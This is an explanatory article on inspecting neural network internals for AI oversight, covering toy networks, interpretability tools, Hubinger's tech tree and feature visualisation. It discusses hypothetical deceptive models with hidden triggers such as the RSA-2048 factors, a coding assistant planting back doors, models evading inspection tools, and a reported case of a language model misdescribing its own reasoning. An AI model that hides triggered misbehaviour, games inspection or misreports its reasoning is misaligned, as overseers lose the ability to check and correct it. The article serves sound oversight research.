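# Transparency via inspection: reading a trained neural network's internals to oversee it

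## What does it mean to make a trained network transparent by inspecting it?

Transparency via inspection is an approach to AI safety in which researchers study the internal numbers of a trained neural network to find out what it computes and why. They do this for an overseer, the person, team or trusted AI system that must judge whether the model is safe to use. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, introduced the name in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on how to train models that never behave unacceptably. Most of the techniques come from interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside trained models.

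### Weights, activations, neurons and channels

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps, and a toy example contains nearly all the important parts. Suppose an engineer wants a network that takes a strip of five pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), and outputs 1 if the strip contains a bright stripe and 0 otherwise.

The first layer of the toy network has two detectors, A and B. Detector A takes two neighbouring pixels, multiplies the left one by −1 and the right one by +1, and adds the results. Detector B does the same with the signs swapped. The network then replaces any negative sum with zero, a step known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU. The multipliers are the network's weights, and the resulting number is an activation. Five pixels make four neighbouring pairs, so each detector runs four times. A detector at one position is a neuron, and the same detector across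 all positions is a channel, so this layer has two channels and eight neurons. The second layer has a single neuron, which adds all eight activations (each with a weight of 1), subtracts 1, and again replaces a negative result with zero.

| Strip of pixels | Activations of A | Activations of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 0 (bright stripe) | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 (one edge) | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
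| 1 1 0 0 1 (dark stripe) | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

Channel A responds where dark turns to bright, and channel B where bright turns to dark. The output neuron activates only when both channels respond. The last row is a mistake, because the engineer wanted the network to detect only bright stripes. Someone who tested the network on bright stripes and single edges would see a perfect score. But someone who inspected it by reading the weights would notice that the output neuron ignores the order of the two edges, and could predict the failure on dark stripes without testing one. The arithmetic is much the same in a real image network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains that every neuron is a weighted sum of neurons in the layer before, followed by a ReLU. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight that it inhibits it.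 But a real network has millions or billions of weights.

There are too many weights to set by hand, so developers choose the layout, start with random weights and let an algorithm adjust them. If the toy network's constant had started at −1.4 instead of −1, its output for the bright stripe would be 0.6, but the correct label is 1. The algorithm would raise the constant slightly to bring the output nearer to the label, and in the same step shift every other weight in whichever direction shrinks the error. After many rounds over many labelled examples, the outputs are mostly right, but the algorithm never checks how the network arrives at them. If the training examples include no dark stripes, the flawed network above makes no errors on them, so training doesn't push it towards the network the engineer had in mind.

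A trained network can work well even though no one wrote down its method. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, repeats the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the training conditions, much as a gardener picks the species and puts up a trellis, and then find out what the training produced.

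### An image classifier and a language model

Much of the early work on inspection used one image classifier, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it for that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It takes a colour image 224 pixels square and passes it through 22 layers of weights, with about 6.8 million weights in total. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture each layer's activations as a cube. Two sides give the position in the image, the third gives the channel, and each cell holds one activation. A layer about two thirds of the way through, called mixed4d, has a grid of 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, which makes 103,488 neurons. Deeper in the network, the grid gets coarser and the channels more numerous.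 The first layer has 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions, and the last cube has 1,024 channels at 7 by 7. The online journal Distill's figure of "around 10,000 unique neurons" for the whole network counts each channel once. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but they did not know why. A technique that works well on this network may therefore do worse on others.

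Language models such as GPT-3 and Claude have a different design, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers between the attention layers handle each token separately and consist of neurons much like those in the toy network. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

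The residual stream is hard to inspect for two reasons. First, many more neurons write to it than it has numbers. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have a hundred times as many. Second, the individual numbers need not mean anything. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that touch it to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect the 700th number to stand for one particular thing. MLP neurons look like a better place to start, although Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with them than with attention layers.

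### Inspection, training and architecture

Hubinger's 2019 essay examined a scheme in which an overseer looks for any situation where a model would act unacceptably, and training then penalises the model for it. He concluded that the scheme is unlikely to work unless the overseer can understand the model's internals, and he named three ways to gain that understanding: transparency via inspection, via training and via architecture.

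Inspection leaves the trained model as it is and applies tools to it. *Transparency Trichotomy*, a later essay that compares the three routes, uses the Circuits thread as its standard example. In this series of Distill articles, researchers work through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They identified 28 of the 64 channels in the first layer as Gabor filters, which respond to edges or fine stripes at a particular angle. Each identification took human judgement, which is the main reason to doubt that the method can keep up with larger models unless somebody automates it.

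With transparency via training, developers reward the model during training for being understandable. Tree regularisation attempts this by penalising networks that only a large decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, could imitate. *Transparency Trichotomy* cites it as an example but says it does not make networks more interpretable. Training on a measure of transparency risks producing a model that scores well on the measure but is no clearer than before.

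The architectural route is to choose a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, instead of a neural network. But decision trees become hard to follow as they grow from five variables to five million, and no readable design competed with ordinary neural networks when *Transparency Trichotomy* appeared. Smaller design changes can still make a neural network easier to inspect. In June 2022, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described softmax linear units, which replace the step after a neuron's weighted sum. Using them increased the share of neurons that seem to match a recognisable concept.

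The three routes can support one another. Hubinger sketched a model with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its search for good actions and its objective. An inspector would check that each part contains what it should and nothing else, and training would reward the model for passing the check. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) largely sets architecture aside as useful but unlikely to be enough. It also distinguishes inspecting a finished model from studying the training process to learn when and why a given feature appeared.

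One reader replied to *Transparency Trichotomy* that all three routes to transparency face the same difficulty, because nobody can yet say what kind of understanding would rule out bad behaviour. The reader argued that an inspector may correctly recognise a set of filters and still not notice that together they carry out a search. The author mostly agreed, answering only that the choice of route affects which kind of understanding one looks for. The objection seems right, and it applies fully to inspection, because correctly labelling a network's parts is not enough to judge the whole network.

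### How inspection differs from testing and from reading a model's reasoning

People usually check a model by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. This is easy and direct, and it can be very informative. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay that distinguishes the study of AI behaviour from "transparency tools" for studying AI cognition, stresses how much serious work on behaviour alone could achieve. But a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try, as with the dark stripe. Tests are least reliable for detecting deceit, because a deceptive model would behave well whenever it recognised a test. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you would not rely on it.

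Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers another source of evidence about how they work. But that text is an output like any other, and it can be wrong about the process that produced it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

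In the same work, the researchers asked the model for a cosine that it could not easily calculate. The model sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but they found no sign of one inside. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead there. These results show that inspection can contradict a model's own account. They are weaker evidence that no calculation took place, because Anthropic estimated that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The method was also slow, since a person needed a few hours to make sense of a prompt of tens of words.

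### Four uses for interpretability

In November 2019 Hubinger published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, based on long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The post lists four uses for interpretability in Olah's order of importance, though Hubinger warned that it gave his own interpretation of Olah's views.

Developers would first audit a model before release, using all their tools to see what it had learned. If it had picked up a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they could discard it and train another. Olah called this a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot. Hubinger added the condition that the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. Olah's team measured its progress with auditing games, in which one researcher plants a flaw in a network and another has to find it. Amodei has since described a more ambitious audit, a "brain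 scan" with a high probability of catching many kinds of problem, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that users could exploit. Anthropic's stated goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Inspection could also help machine learning researchers design models. They mostly improve models by trying things and keeping whatever raises the score. If they understood why a model works, they could design the next one deliberately and foresee more of its failures. Olah also expected professional standards to change. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen a structural analysis, they notice when one is missing. Better understanding would probably also speed up the development of more capable AI, but Olah bet that the benefits would outweigh this drawback.

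Interpretability could also let people give feedback on a model's process as well as its answers. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for faults that rarely surface in behaviour during training, such as subtle discrimination. They also warned that training a model to look right in interpretability tools may make those tools misleading. Inspection used this way becomes part of transparency via training and shares its main weakness.

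The last use is what Olah called microscope AI. People would train a model to predict data, never let it act in the world, and look inside it for what it had learned. For example, a microscope version of Google Translate would give users the knowledge of language that the system had to acquire in order to translate, rather than translations. People would use that knowledge to make their own decisions, and nobody would need to build an AI agent. This requires far more from inspection than an audit does, because the understanding itself is the useful product. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and placed most of his hopes in the other three uses.

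## What would an overseer need to learn from inside a model?

Passing its safety tests is evidence that a model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how long people will use the model and whether the model can distinguish a test from real use. Hubinger discusses both points in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, and he bases his list of what transparency should provide on the cases that testing cannot cover.

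### How far a clean record goes

Hubinger's standard for a model is acceptability, an idea he took from Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who mentored this work at OpenAI. Christiano set two conditions for the standard. People can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour at all times should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is achieving nothing, so a coding assistant may write a buggy program but may not deliberately hide a back door in it.

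Suppose a model has gone through m training steps without an unacceptable act, and will then run for n steps in deployment, when people use it. Assume that every step has the same unknown chance p of being acceptable, independently of the others, and that before training every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely (a uniform prior).

The chance of trouble in deployment then follows from a ranking argument. One can simulate a step by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and calling the step acceptable if the number falls below p. Since p is itself equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, k acceptable steps in a row mean that p is the largest of k + 1 random numbers. The chance of that is 1/(k + 1). So:

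- The chance of a clean record through training is 1/(m + 1).
- The chance of a clean record through both training and deployment is 1/(m + n + 1).
- If training was clean, the chance that deployment is clean too is the ratio of these, (m + 1)/(m + n + 1).
- The chance of at least one unacceptable act in deployment is the remainder, n/(m + n + 1).

After a million training steps without a failure, the risk of at least one failure is 10,000/1,010,001, or just under 1%, over 10,000 deployment steps and almost exactly 50% over a million. Clean training is therefore reassuring only if deployment is much shorter than training, which Hubinger thought would be hard to arrange.

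These figures are probably too pessimistic for a typical model. The uniform prior gives a 50% chance, before any training, that the model misbehaves at more than half of all steps, and Hubinger calls it conservative. The risk also falls quickly if people can recover from a single failure. If only a second failure does lasting harm, he approximates the risk by squaring the original, which reduces the 1% to about 1 in 10,000.

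The formula holds even for a model that aims to misbehave, provided that it cannot tell training from deployment. Suppose its only aim is to misbehave at some point in deployment, and developers will correct it if it does so earlier. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random at a low rate. If training and deployment each last a million steps, the best rate is about seven times in ten million steps. Hubinger's result for the risk in deployment is n/(m + n), which in this case is again 50%.

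### A trigger nobody can construct

Christiano's RSA-2048 example drops the condition that the model cannot tell the difference. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a factoring competition, the product of two primes that nobody has published. Multiplying is much easier than factoring. Anyone can confirm with a pencil that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding the factors from 8,633 alone takes longer, and at 617 digits the gap is enormous. In the example, a model behaves perfectly until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and then misbehaves. Testers cannot write that input, but someone may publish the factors one day, and they could then easily end up in the model's input.

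For this model, p is 1 throughout training and drops to 0 when the factors appear, so an overseer learns nothing about the trigger even from a trillion clean steps.

Any condition that is easier to check than to produce would also work. A model could wait until 2030. Testers can type a false date, but they would struggle to write a convincing year of news to match. Hubinger also suggested a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019 this was even harder for testers to produce than the factors of RSA-2048, which certainly exist, because nobody knew whether there was a proof. Levent Alpöge released one on 20 November 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. A model built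 in 2019 to wait for that proof could have passed seven years of tests.

Christiano gets around the problem by letting the overseer describe a dangerous situation without producing it. He calls such a description a pseudo-input. An example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger estimates the risk as the chance that the description comes true in deployment, multiplied by the chance that the model would misbehave if it did. If there is a 30% chance that the factors reach the model, and it would certainly misbehave on seeing them, the risk is 30%.

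An overseer can estimate the first of these numbers by following the news, but it may change quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they did not name the algorithms. The other number is about the model, and since nobody can run the experiment, the overseer has to get it from the model's internals.

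### Four things to find out

Hubinger listed four kinds of information that transparency should provide: what the model knows, what its decisions depend on, what it would do in situations nobody can stage, and what it is trying to achieve. A hypothetical coding assistant with the RSA-2048 trigger illustrates what each kind of finding might look like.

The model uses some facts that never appear in its output. Finding all 617 digits of RSA-2048 in the assistant's weights would prove little, because the number is on the web and the model could have memorised it. A feature that tracks whether the current task is a test would be more worrying, but it would also be useful. If the overseer could read how the model predicts deployment will differ from training, they could use the model only where it predicts no difference, and the formula would apply again.

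Stored knowledge matters only if the model's behavior depends on it. The inspector might trace the assistant's decision to write honest code back to a small group of neurons that multiply two numbers from the input and compare the product with the stored digits. On every input anyone has tried, the product doesn't match the digits and the code is honest. The inspector now knows that the honesty depends on this mismatch, which no test could have shown.

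The inspector next needs to know what the assistant would do if the numbers did match. Nobody can supply the factors, but the inspector can overwrite the activations of those neurons as if there had been a match, and let the rest of the network run. If the assistant then writes a back door, the inspector has seen the behaviour without needing the input that triggers it. This works only if the inspector can locate the check. The same check could be scrambled across thousands of neurons, and working out whether two circuits compute the same function generally takes a great deal of computation. However, Hubinger argued that a condition the model cannot recognise should make no difference to its behaviour, so the overseer can ignore all such triggers.

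Some models may choose what to do by searching through possible plans and scoring them. For these models, Hubinger wanted access to the objective, the standard used to score plans. An inspector might find that a coding assistant ranks programs by how likely a reviewer is to approve them, not by whether they work. An overseer who knew this could predict trouble in many situations that nobody had thought to describe, which knowing about a single trigger would not allow. But a capable model may not keep its objective in one place, or may not have one at all. A correct reading can also go out of date. Hubinger describes a model that is not deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation.

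In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer is unsure by default and approves a model only when it is transparent enough that any unacceptable behaviour would show. The overseer therefore rejects an opaque model even without proof that it is dangerous. This makes the overseer harder to fool, but developers then have to find a model that is both capable and transparent enough to pass, which Hubinger considered the most critical condition. If no such model exists, a strict overseer will reject everything, and developers will be tempted to do without an overseer.

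### Claims about one part and claims about every part

Studying a few well-chosen neurons could produce most of these findings, but approving a model takes more than that. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger distinguishes best-case transparency (understanding a chosen part of a model) from worst-case transparency (being able to say whether a property exists anywhere in the model). For example, "this neuron detects cats" is a best-case claim, while "some neuron in this network detects cats" is a worst-case claim because it covers every neuron.

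The difference is greatest when the overseer needs to know that something is absent. An inspector can show that a network has a cat detector by finding one, but to show that it has none, they must rule out every candidate. InceptionV1's mixed4d layer alone has 528 channels, and correctly explaining 527 of them would not rule out a cat detector in the last one. Two channels might also detect cats only in combination, so the inspector would have to check the layer's 139,128 pairs, as well as larger groups and other layers.

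To judge a model safe, an overseer mostly needs to know that no part of it is dangerous. Knowing that a particular part is safe helps only a little. The hardest cases are properties that people would recognise if they saw them but cannot find an input to reveal, such as the RSA-2048 trigger. By Hubinger's account, most transparency work up to 2022 was best-case. Researchers chose which parts to study and began with the ones easiest to interpret.

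### The levels of the tech tree

In strategy games, a tech tree is a chart of which inventions a player needs before others become available. Hubinger's version has eight levels of transparency. They fit roughly into a grid, with harder questions about the model further down and more demanding questions about training further right.

| | The finished model | How training produced it | Tools that stay accurate when developers train against them |
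|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen parts | 1. What does this part do? | 2. Why did this part develop? | 3. Can training give a part a chosen property? |
| The whole model, if it is not deceptive | 4. Is this property anywhere in the model? | 5. Why did the property develop? | 6. Can training keep the property out of the whole model? |
| The whole model, even if it is deceptive | Included in 7 | 7. Did deception develop, and when? | 8. Can training remove the deception? |

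A "deceptive" model here is one that understands it is in training and behaves well to get through it. Many models can produce a lie, but that alone does not make them deceptive in this sense.

Inspection in the plain sense begins at level 1, best-case inspection, where researchers could reliably explain most of the main parts of most trained models. Hubinger thought this was the most achievable level because he saw scale as the only obstacle. With enough researchers, existing methods might be sufficient for a few important models, but explaining any model quickly would require a lot of automation. He also thought that everything else depends on this level, because people who make broad claims about a model that they can't trace to particular circuits can easily fool themselves.

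Yet level 1 would not protect an overseer against deception. The deception might be in the parts that nobody has explained, or in the way that well-understood parts interact. A model that knew about the tools could also avoid thinking about deception most of the time. If inspectors found deception by luck and developers changed the training to prevent it, they could not tell whether the change had removed the deception or only made it invisible.

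Level 4 is worst-case inspection of non-deceptive models. It would let an overseer reliably determine whether such a model has learned a certain fact, or whether it runs a search anywhere inside. The tools would only need to work on models that ordinary training produces, not on every conceivable network. One route is to extend level 1 until it explains the whole model. Hubinger expected it to be easier for developers to use level 3 tools to train a model to be readable throughout. In 2022 he could point to very little progress at this level, and researchers still disagree about whether it is reachable for large models.

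Even with complete success at level 4, the tools would be reliable only if the model were not deceptive, and an overseer could not use them to find out whether it was. The overseer therefore wouldn't know whether to believe a reassuring answer.

Closing the gap would require tools that work on a model that is actively evading them. Hubinger puts this at level 7 and expects it to be extremely difficult. A model could evade inspection without knowing how its thoughts appear in its activations, by deciding early on to behave well until something very strange happens and only then reconsidering. Before that, there might be hardly any scheming for an inspector to find. Hubinger compares this to beating a lie detector, which he guesses people could learn to do against any device that neuroscience could currently build. Researchers can read every activation in a model, which they can't do with a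 brain, but a model may have more control over its own thinking than a person does.

The grid has no separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model, because Hubinger suspected that the only workable method is to watch the model during training and catch it planning its evasion. His argument gives a reason to think watching would be enough, but it does not show that nothing else would work. Inspecting finished models may have a better chance than the tree suggests.

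Hubinger hoped to avoid the contest by having an overseer look for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and having developers train models not to have it. He calls this precursor checking, and it is why he saw level 6 as the point where solving alignment comes within reach. For this to work, the overseer must be sure that deception requires the precursor. A model that plans only a short way ahead might still cooperate with later versions of itself, and so act much like one that plans for the long term.

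### Scalability, gameability and quality

The tech tree ranks what an overseer might want to know. Mark Xu's *Transparency Trichotomy* proposes three criteria for judging the methods meant to provide that knowledge.

Scalability is how well a method works with more parameters, data and computing power. Xu thought that machines might take over most of the human labour in inspection, leaving people to handle the unusual cases. He also cited evidence that networks divide into surprisingly separate modules when their less important weights are removed, so different people could inspect different modules. *Prospects for alignment automation*, a later essay, argues that automated progress in interpretability is likely because a computer can check some of the results. It warns that simple automation may help only with safety problems that have a well-specified objective. Finding the neurons that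 an answer depends on could qualify, but what an overseer wants to know is much closer to whether there is anything worrying in the model, and that search has no well-specified objective.

Gameability is how much a tool loses its value when something optimises against it. Xu thought that inspection is about as gameable as the human judgement it relies on, and that the most likely source of optimisation pressure is a deceptive model. Efficiency conflicts with resistance to gaming, because a tool that runs efficiently on a huge network probably measures a simple proxy for what the overseer cares about, and a proxy is easier to game. Developers could try to make gaming harder by removing information about the tools from the training data. Hubinger doubts this would help much with a large language model, which would probably learn that such tools exist even if the details stayed secret.

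Quality is the level and type of understanding that a method provides. It depends partly on how small a unit the method can examine and how precise the resulting predictions are. For example, reading the toy network's weights and predicting an output of 1 for a dark stripe is a stronger result than finding that a neuron "has something to do with stripes." Xu left it to experiments to determine how good inspection could become.

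Researchers disagree about what to measure in those experiments. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* distinguishes between learning something real about how a model works and improving a chosen metric, such as the rate of deception. A method can do well at either and badly at the other. A better score reassures an overseer mainly about situations like those where it was measured, so it has the same weakness as a clean test record.

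### What kind of understanding would be enough?

The reader who objected that nobody can say what kind of understanding would rule out bad behaviour also thought Xu's three criteria were irrelevant. They measure how much understanding a method yields and how efficiently, but not whether it is the right kind. Developers don't know which quantity to reward if they want to train for transparency, or which design features matter if they want to design for it. Inspectors likewise don't know what to look for or when to stop.

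In one of Hubinger's hard cases, an inspector finds and correctly labels a part of a model that predicts which actions the overseer would judge unacceptable. The model may use these predictions to avoid unacceptable actions, or to work out when it can misbehave without the overseer objecting. The label is correct either way, so to tell which is happening, the overseer also needs to know how the rest of the model uses that part.

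Xu conceded that he had made almost no progress on this problem. But his essay supports his one defence, that the choice of route affects which kind of understanding to look for. A measure used in training has to be a differentiable function, a formula that lets an algorithm work out how to adjust each weight, so it will probably be simple. An inspector can use judgements that nobody could write as a formula. This is a fair reason to treat the routes separately, but it does not answer the objection.

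In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger wanted developers to show that they understand what sort of model they have and why they got it, with stricter demands for more capable models. He admitted it was very unclear what would count as proof. A suitable test should not favour any one method, and passing it should require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures.

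None of the existing ways to measure how well someone understands a model satisfied Hubinger. Developers could be tested on predicting how their model will behave on new tasks, but they could do this by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either. Success on tasks that people can stage also may not carry over to an RSA-2048 trigger, which they cannot stage. Auditing games measure how good the tools are, not how well anyone understands a particular model. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests an explanation of a network's behaviour, but Hubinger objected that the useless explanation "the whole model matters for everything" would pass. A reply described experiments at Redwood that penalise larger explanations and let an adversary look for supposedly unimportant parts that have a large effect.

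In a follow-up comment, Hubinger suggested a more modest standard, which he credited to a conversation with Olah. Developers would have to explain, after each failure, exactly why it happened. This would still be difficult, and a team that managed it might understand its models well enough to prevent a catastrophe. The standard suits a world in which AI advances slowly and early failures are small enough to survive, but it gives no protection if the first serious failure is irreversible.

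## How does feature visualisation show what part of a network responds to?

The first level of Hubinger's tech tree is working out what a chosen part of a model does. In an image network, researchers often start by finding which images activate that part most. They can search a collection of photographs, or they can use feature visualisation to generate an image. An algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels a little at a time until the image strongly activates the chosen part. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described the version that much later work builds on, and published images for every channel of InceptionV1.

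### Following the gradient

In feature visualisation, an algorithm adjusts the image while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas in training it adjusts the weights to suit a fixed set of images. Both use the gradient, which lists, for each adjustable number, how fast the result would rise if that number went up.

Consider a unit that takes two pixels, p and q, with weights 3 and 4. Its activation is 3p + 4q, so the gradient is (3, 4) for every image. Moving the pixels in that direction always raises the activation, so without a limit the pixel values would grow forever. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method and set a limit by fixing the image's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Suppose the length must be 1 and the image starts at (1, 0). Each step adds a tenth of the gradient and then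 rescales the image to length 1.

| Step | Image (p, q) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.00, 0.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |
| Eventually | (0.60, 0.80) | 5.00 |

The steps lead to the weights divided by their length, which is 5. This image gives a higher activation than any other image of length 1, because the activation equals 5 times the cosine of the angle between the image and the weights, and a cosine is never more than 1. So for a unit whose inputs are pixels, the best image is a picture of its weights, which can be found without an algorithm. Deeper in a network, a neuron's weights apply to other neurons rather than pixels, so a picture of them would mean little. But the algorithm can still calculate the gradient by working backwards through the layers, as in training.

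Most later work replaces the fixed length with a penalty. The algorithm then looks for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the activation of the target, R(x) is large for images the researchers want to avoid, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the sum of the squared pixel values as R. With λ = 2.5, the two-pixel unit's objective is 3p + 4q − 2.5(p² + q²). Its gradient is (3 − 5p, 4 − 5q), which reaches zero at (0.6, 0.8), the same answer as before.

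The target can be almost anything the network calculates:

| Target | What the algorithm raises |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One detector's activation at one position |
| Channel | One detector's activations at all positions |
| Layer | The sum of the squares of all the layer's activations |
| Class score | The network's score for one class, such as "banana" |

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* use a channel as the target. When the target is a class, maximising its score works better than maximising its probability. A classifier's last step, called softmax, turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The algorithm can therefore make "banana" more probable by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes, without making the image any more like a banana. Simonyan and colleagues tried both and got poor images from probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found the same, though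 they thought the reason might simply be that softmax makes the optimisation harder.

### Why the plain method produces noise

On a real network, this procedure alone gives an image full of fine, meaningless texture that still activates the target strongly. Researchers call this texture high-frequency noise because its brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. It seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change a network's answer.

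Part of the noise arises because many layers skip positions. Suppose a detector three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, covering pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If all the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at pixels 3 and 5, so the algorithm changes them twice as fast. In a two-dimensional image this produces a checkerboard, and every layer that skips positions adds another. Pooling layers, which summarise groups of neighbouring activations, have the same effect. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not consider this a full explanation.

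The algorithm can also produce images unlike anything in the training data. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) point out in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* that the vast space of possible images contains many that excite a neuron without resembling anything it learned to detect. Researchers therefore have to push the algorithm towards more natural images, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

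### What each remedy does and costs

**Frequency penalties** target the noise directly. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a strip of five pixels, the noisy pattern 0 1 0 1 0 has a total variation of 4, the stripe 0 0 1 1 0 has 2, and a uniform grey strip has 0. Blurring the image slightly after each step works similarly. But a single edge, such as 0 0 1 1 1, has a total variation of 1, so the penalty also discourages real edges. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, reduces this problem only slightly.

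**Random transformations** shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. Noise that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels stops working when it moves, while a picture of an ear still activates an ear detector. In *Feature Visualization*, each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The transformations also reduce how strongly the final image activates its target. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) removed them when applying the 2017 method to a newer image classifier. The average class score rose from 3.2 to 12.4, but the images became less like real photographs of their class.

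**Learned priors** use a second network that has learned what photographs look like. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a realistic image, and had the algorithm adjust the code instead of the pixels, so it could only find images that the generator could produce. Keeping each number in the code within its normal range improved the images considerably. The results were the most realistic of their time, but it is hard to know which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. The method worked best on the network whose features the generator had learned to turn back into images. The images were worse for InceptionV1 and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, a design even less like the original network. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this mismatch made the images worse, but could not rule out that gradients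 pass less well through deeper networks.

**A decorrelated Fourier basis** changes the steps the algorithm takes but not its objective. Suppose the gradient would raise one pixel by 3 and lower its neighbour by 1. That step combines a shared change of (+1, +1) with an opposing change of (+2, −2). Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so suppose their shared brightness varies three times as much as the difference between them. If the algorithm rescales these two quantities so that both vary equally, its step makes the shared change nine times as large. One factor of three arises because a unit of the rescaled brightness moves the pixels three times as far, and the other because this makes the activation three times as sensitive to it. The step becomes (+9, +9) plus (+2, −2), or (+11, +7), so both pixels get brighter. It still raises the activation and widens the gap between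 the pixels by 4, as the original step did, but 4 is less than half the new shared change of 9, whereas it was four times the original shared change of 1.

The Fourier basis extends this to the whole image by describing it as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. Most of the variation in photographs is in the broad waves, so rescaling makes these change faster. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also separated the colours, because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. Their images looked better and formed sooner, but the researchers could not tell whether the change of basis only saved time or also led to a different final image. The new basis still allows noise to form if the gradient keeps pushing the image towards it.

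They combined this basis with the random transformations and ran 2,560 steps per image. They avoided learned priors, so their images are less realistic than Nguyen and colleagues', but what appears in them is more likely to come from InceptionV1.

### Several images for one channel

A single optimised image can mislead even when it is clear. Optimising an image for channel 143 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4a produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all showed fur. Photographs that activated the channel mostly confirmed that it responds to fur, and one of them showed a spoon with a colour and texture close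 to dog fur.

The diversity term compares the textures of the images. For each image, the algorithm builds a table called a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer. Each entry multiplies the activations of the two channels at each position and adds up the results, so it records which channels are active together but not where. The algorithm then takes the cosine between the tables of every two images and adds a minus sign:

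diversity = − Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), over all a and b with a ≠ b

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so each cosine lies between 0 and 1. For four images, this term is −12 if their textures are identical, because the sum counts each of the six pairs twice, and 0 if they have no texture in common. Maximising the term together with the activation favours images that differ in texture but still activate the target.

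For a channel in a later layer, the term produced images of several kinds of ball. For another, it produced cats, foxes and cars, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each channel stands for one thing. Pushing the images to differ can also add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, or combine things unnaturally. For example, the ball images did not separate cleanly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. A surprising image is therefore a reason to check photographs, as with the fur channel, before concluding anything about the network.

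### Why not just look at photographs?

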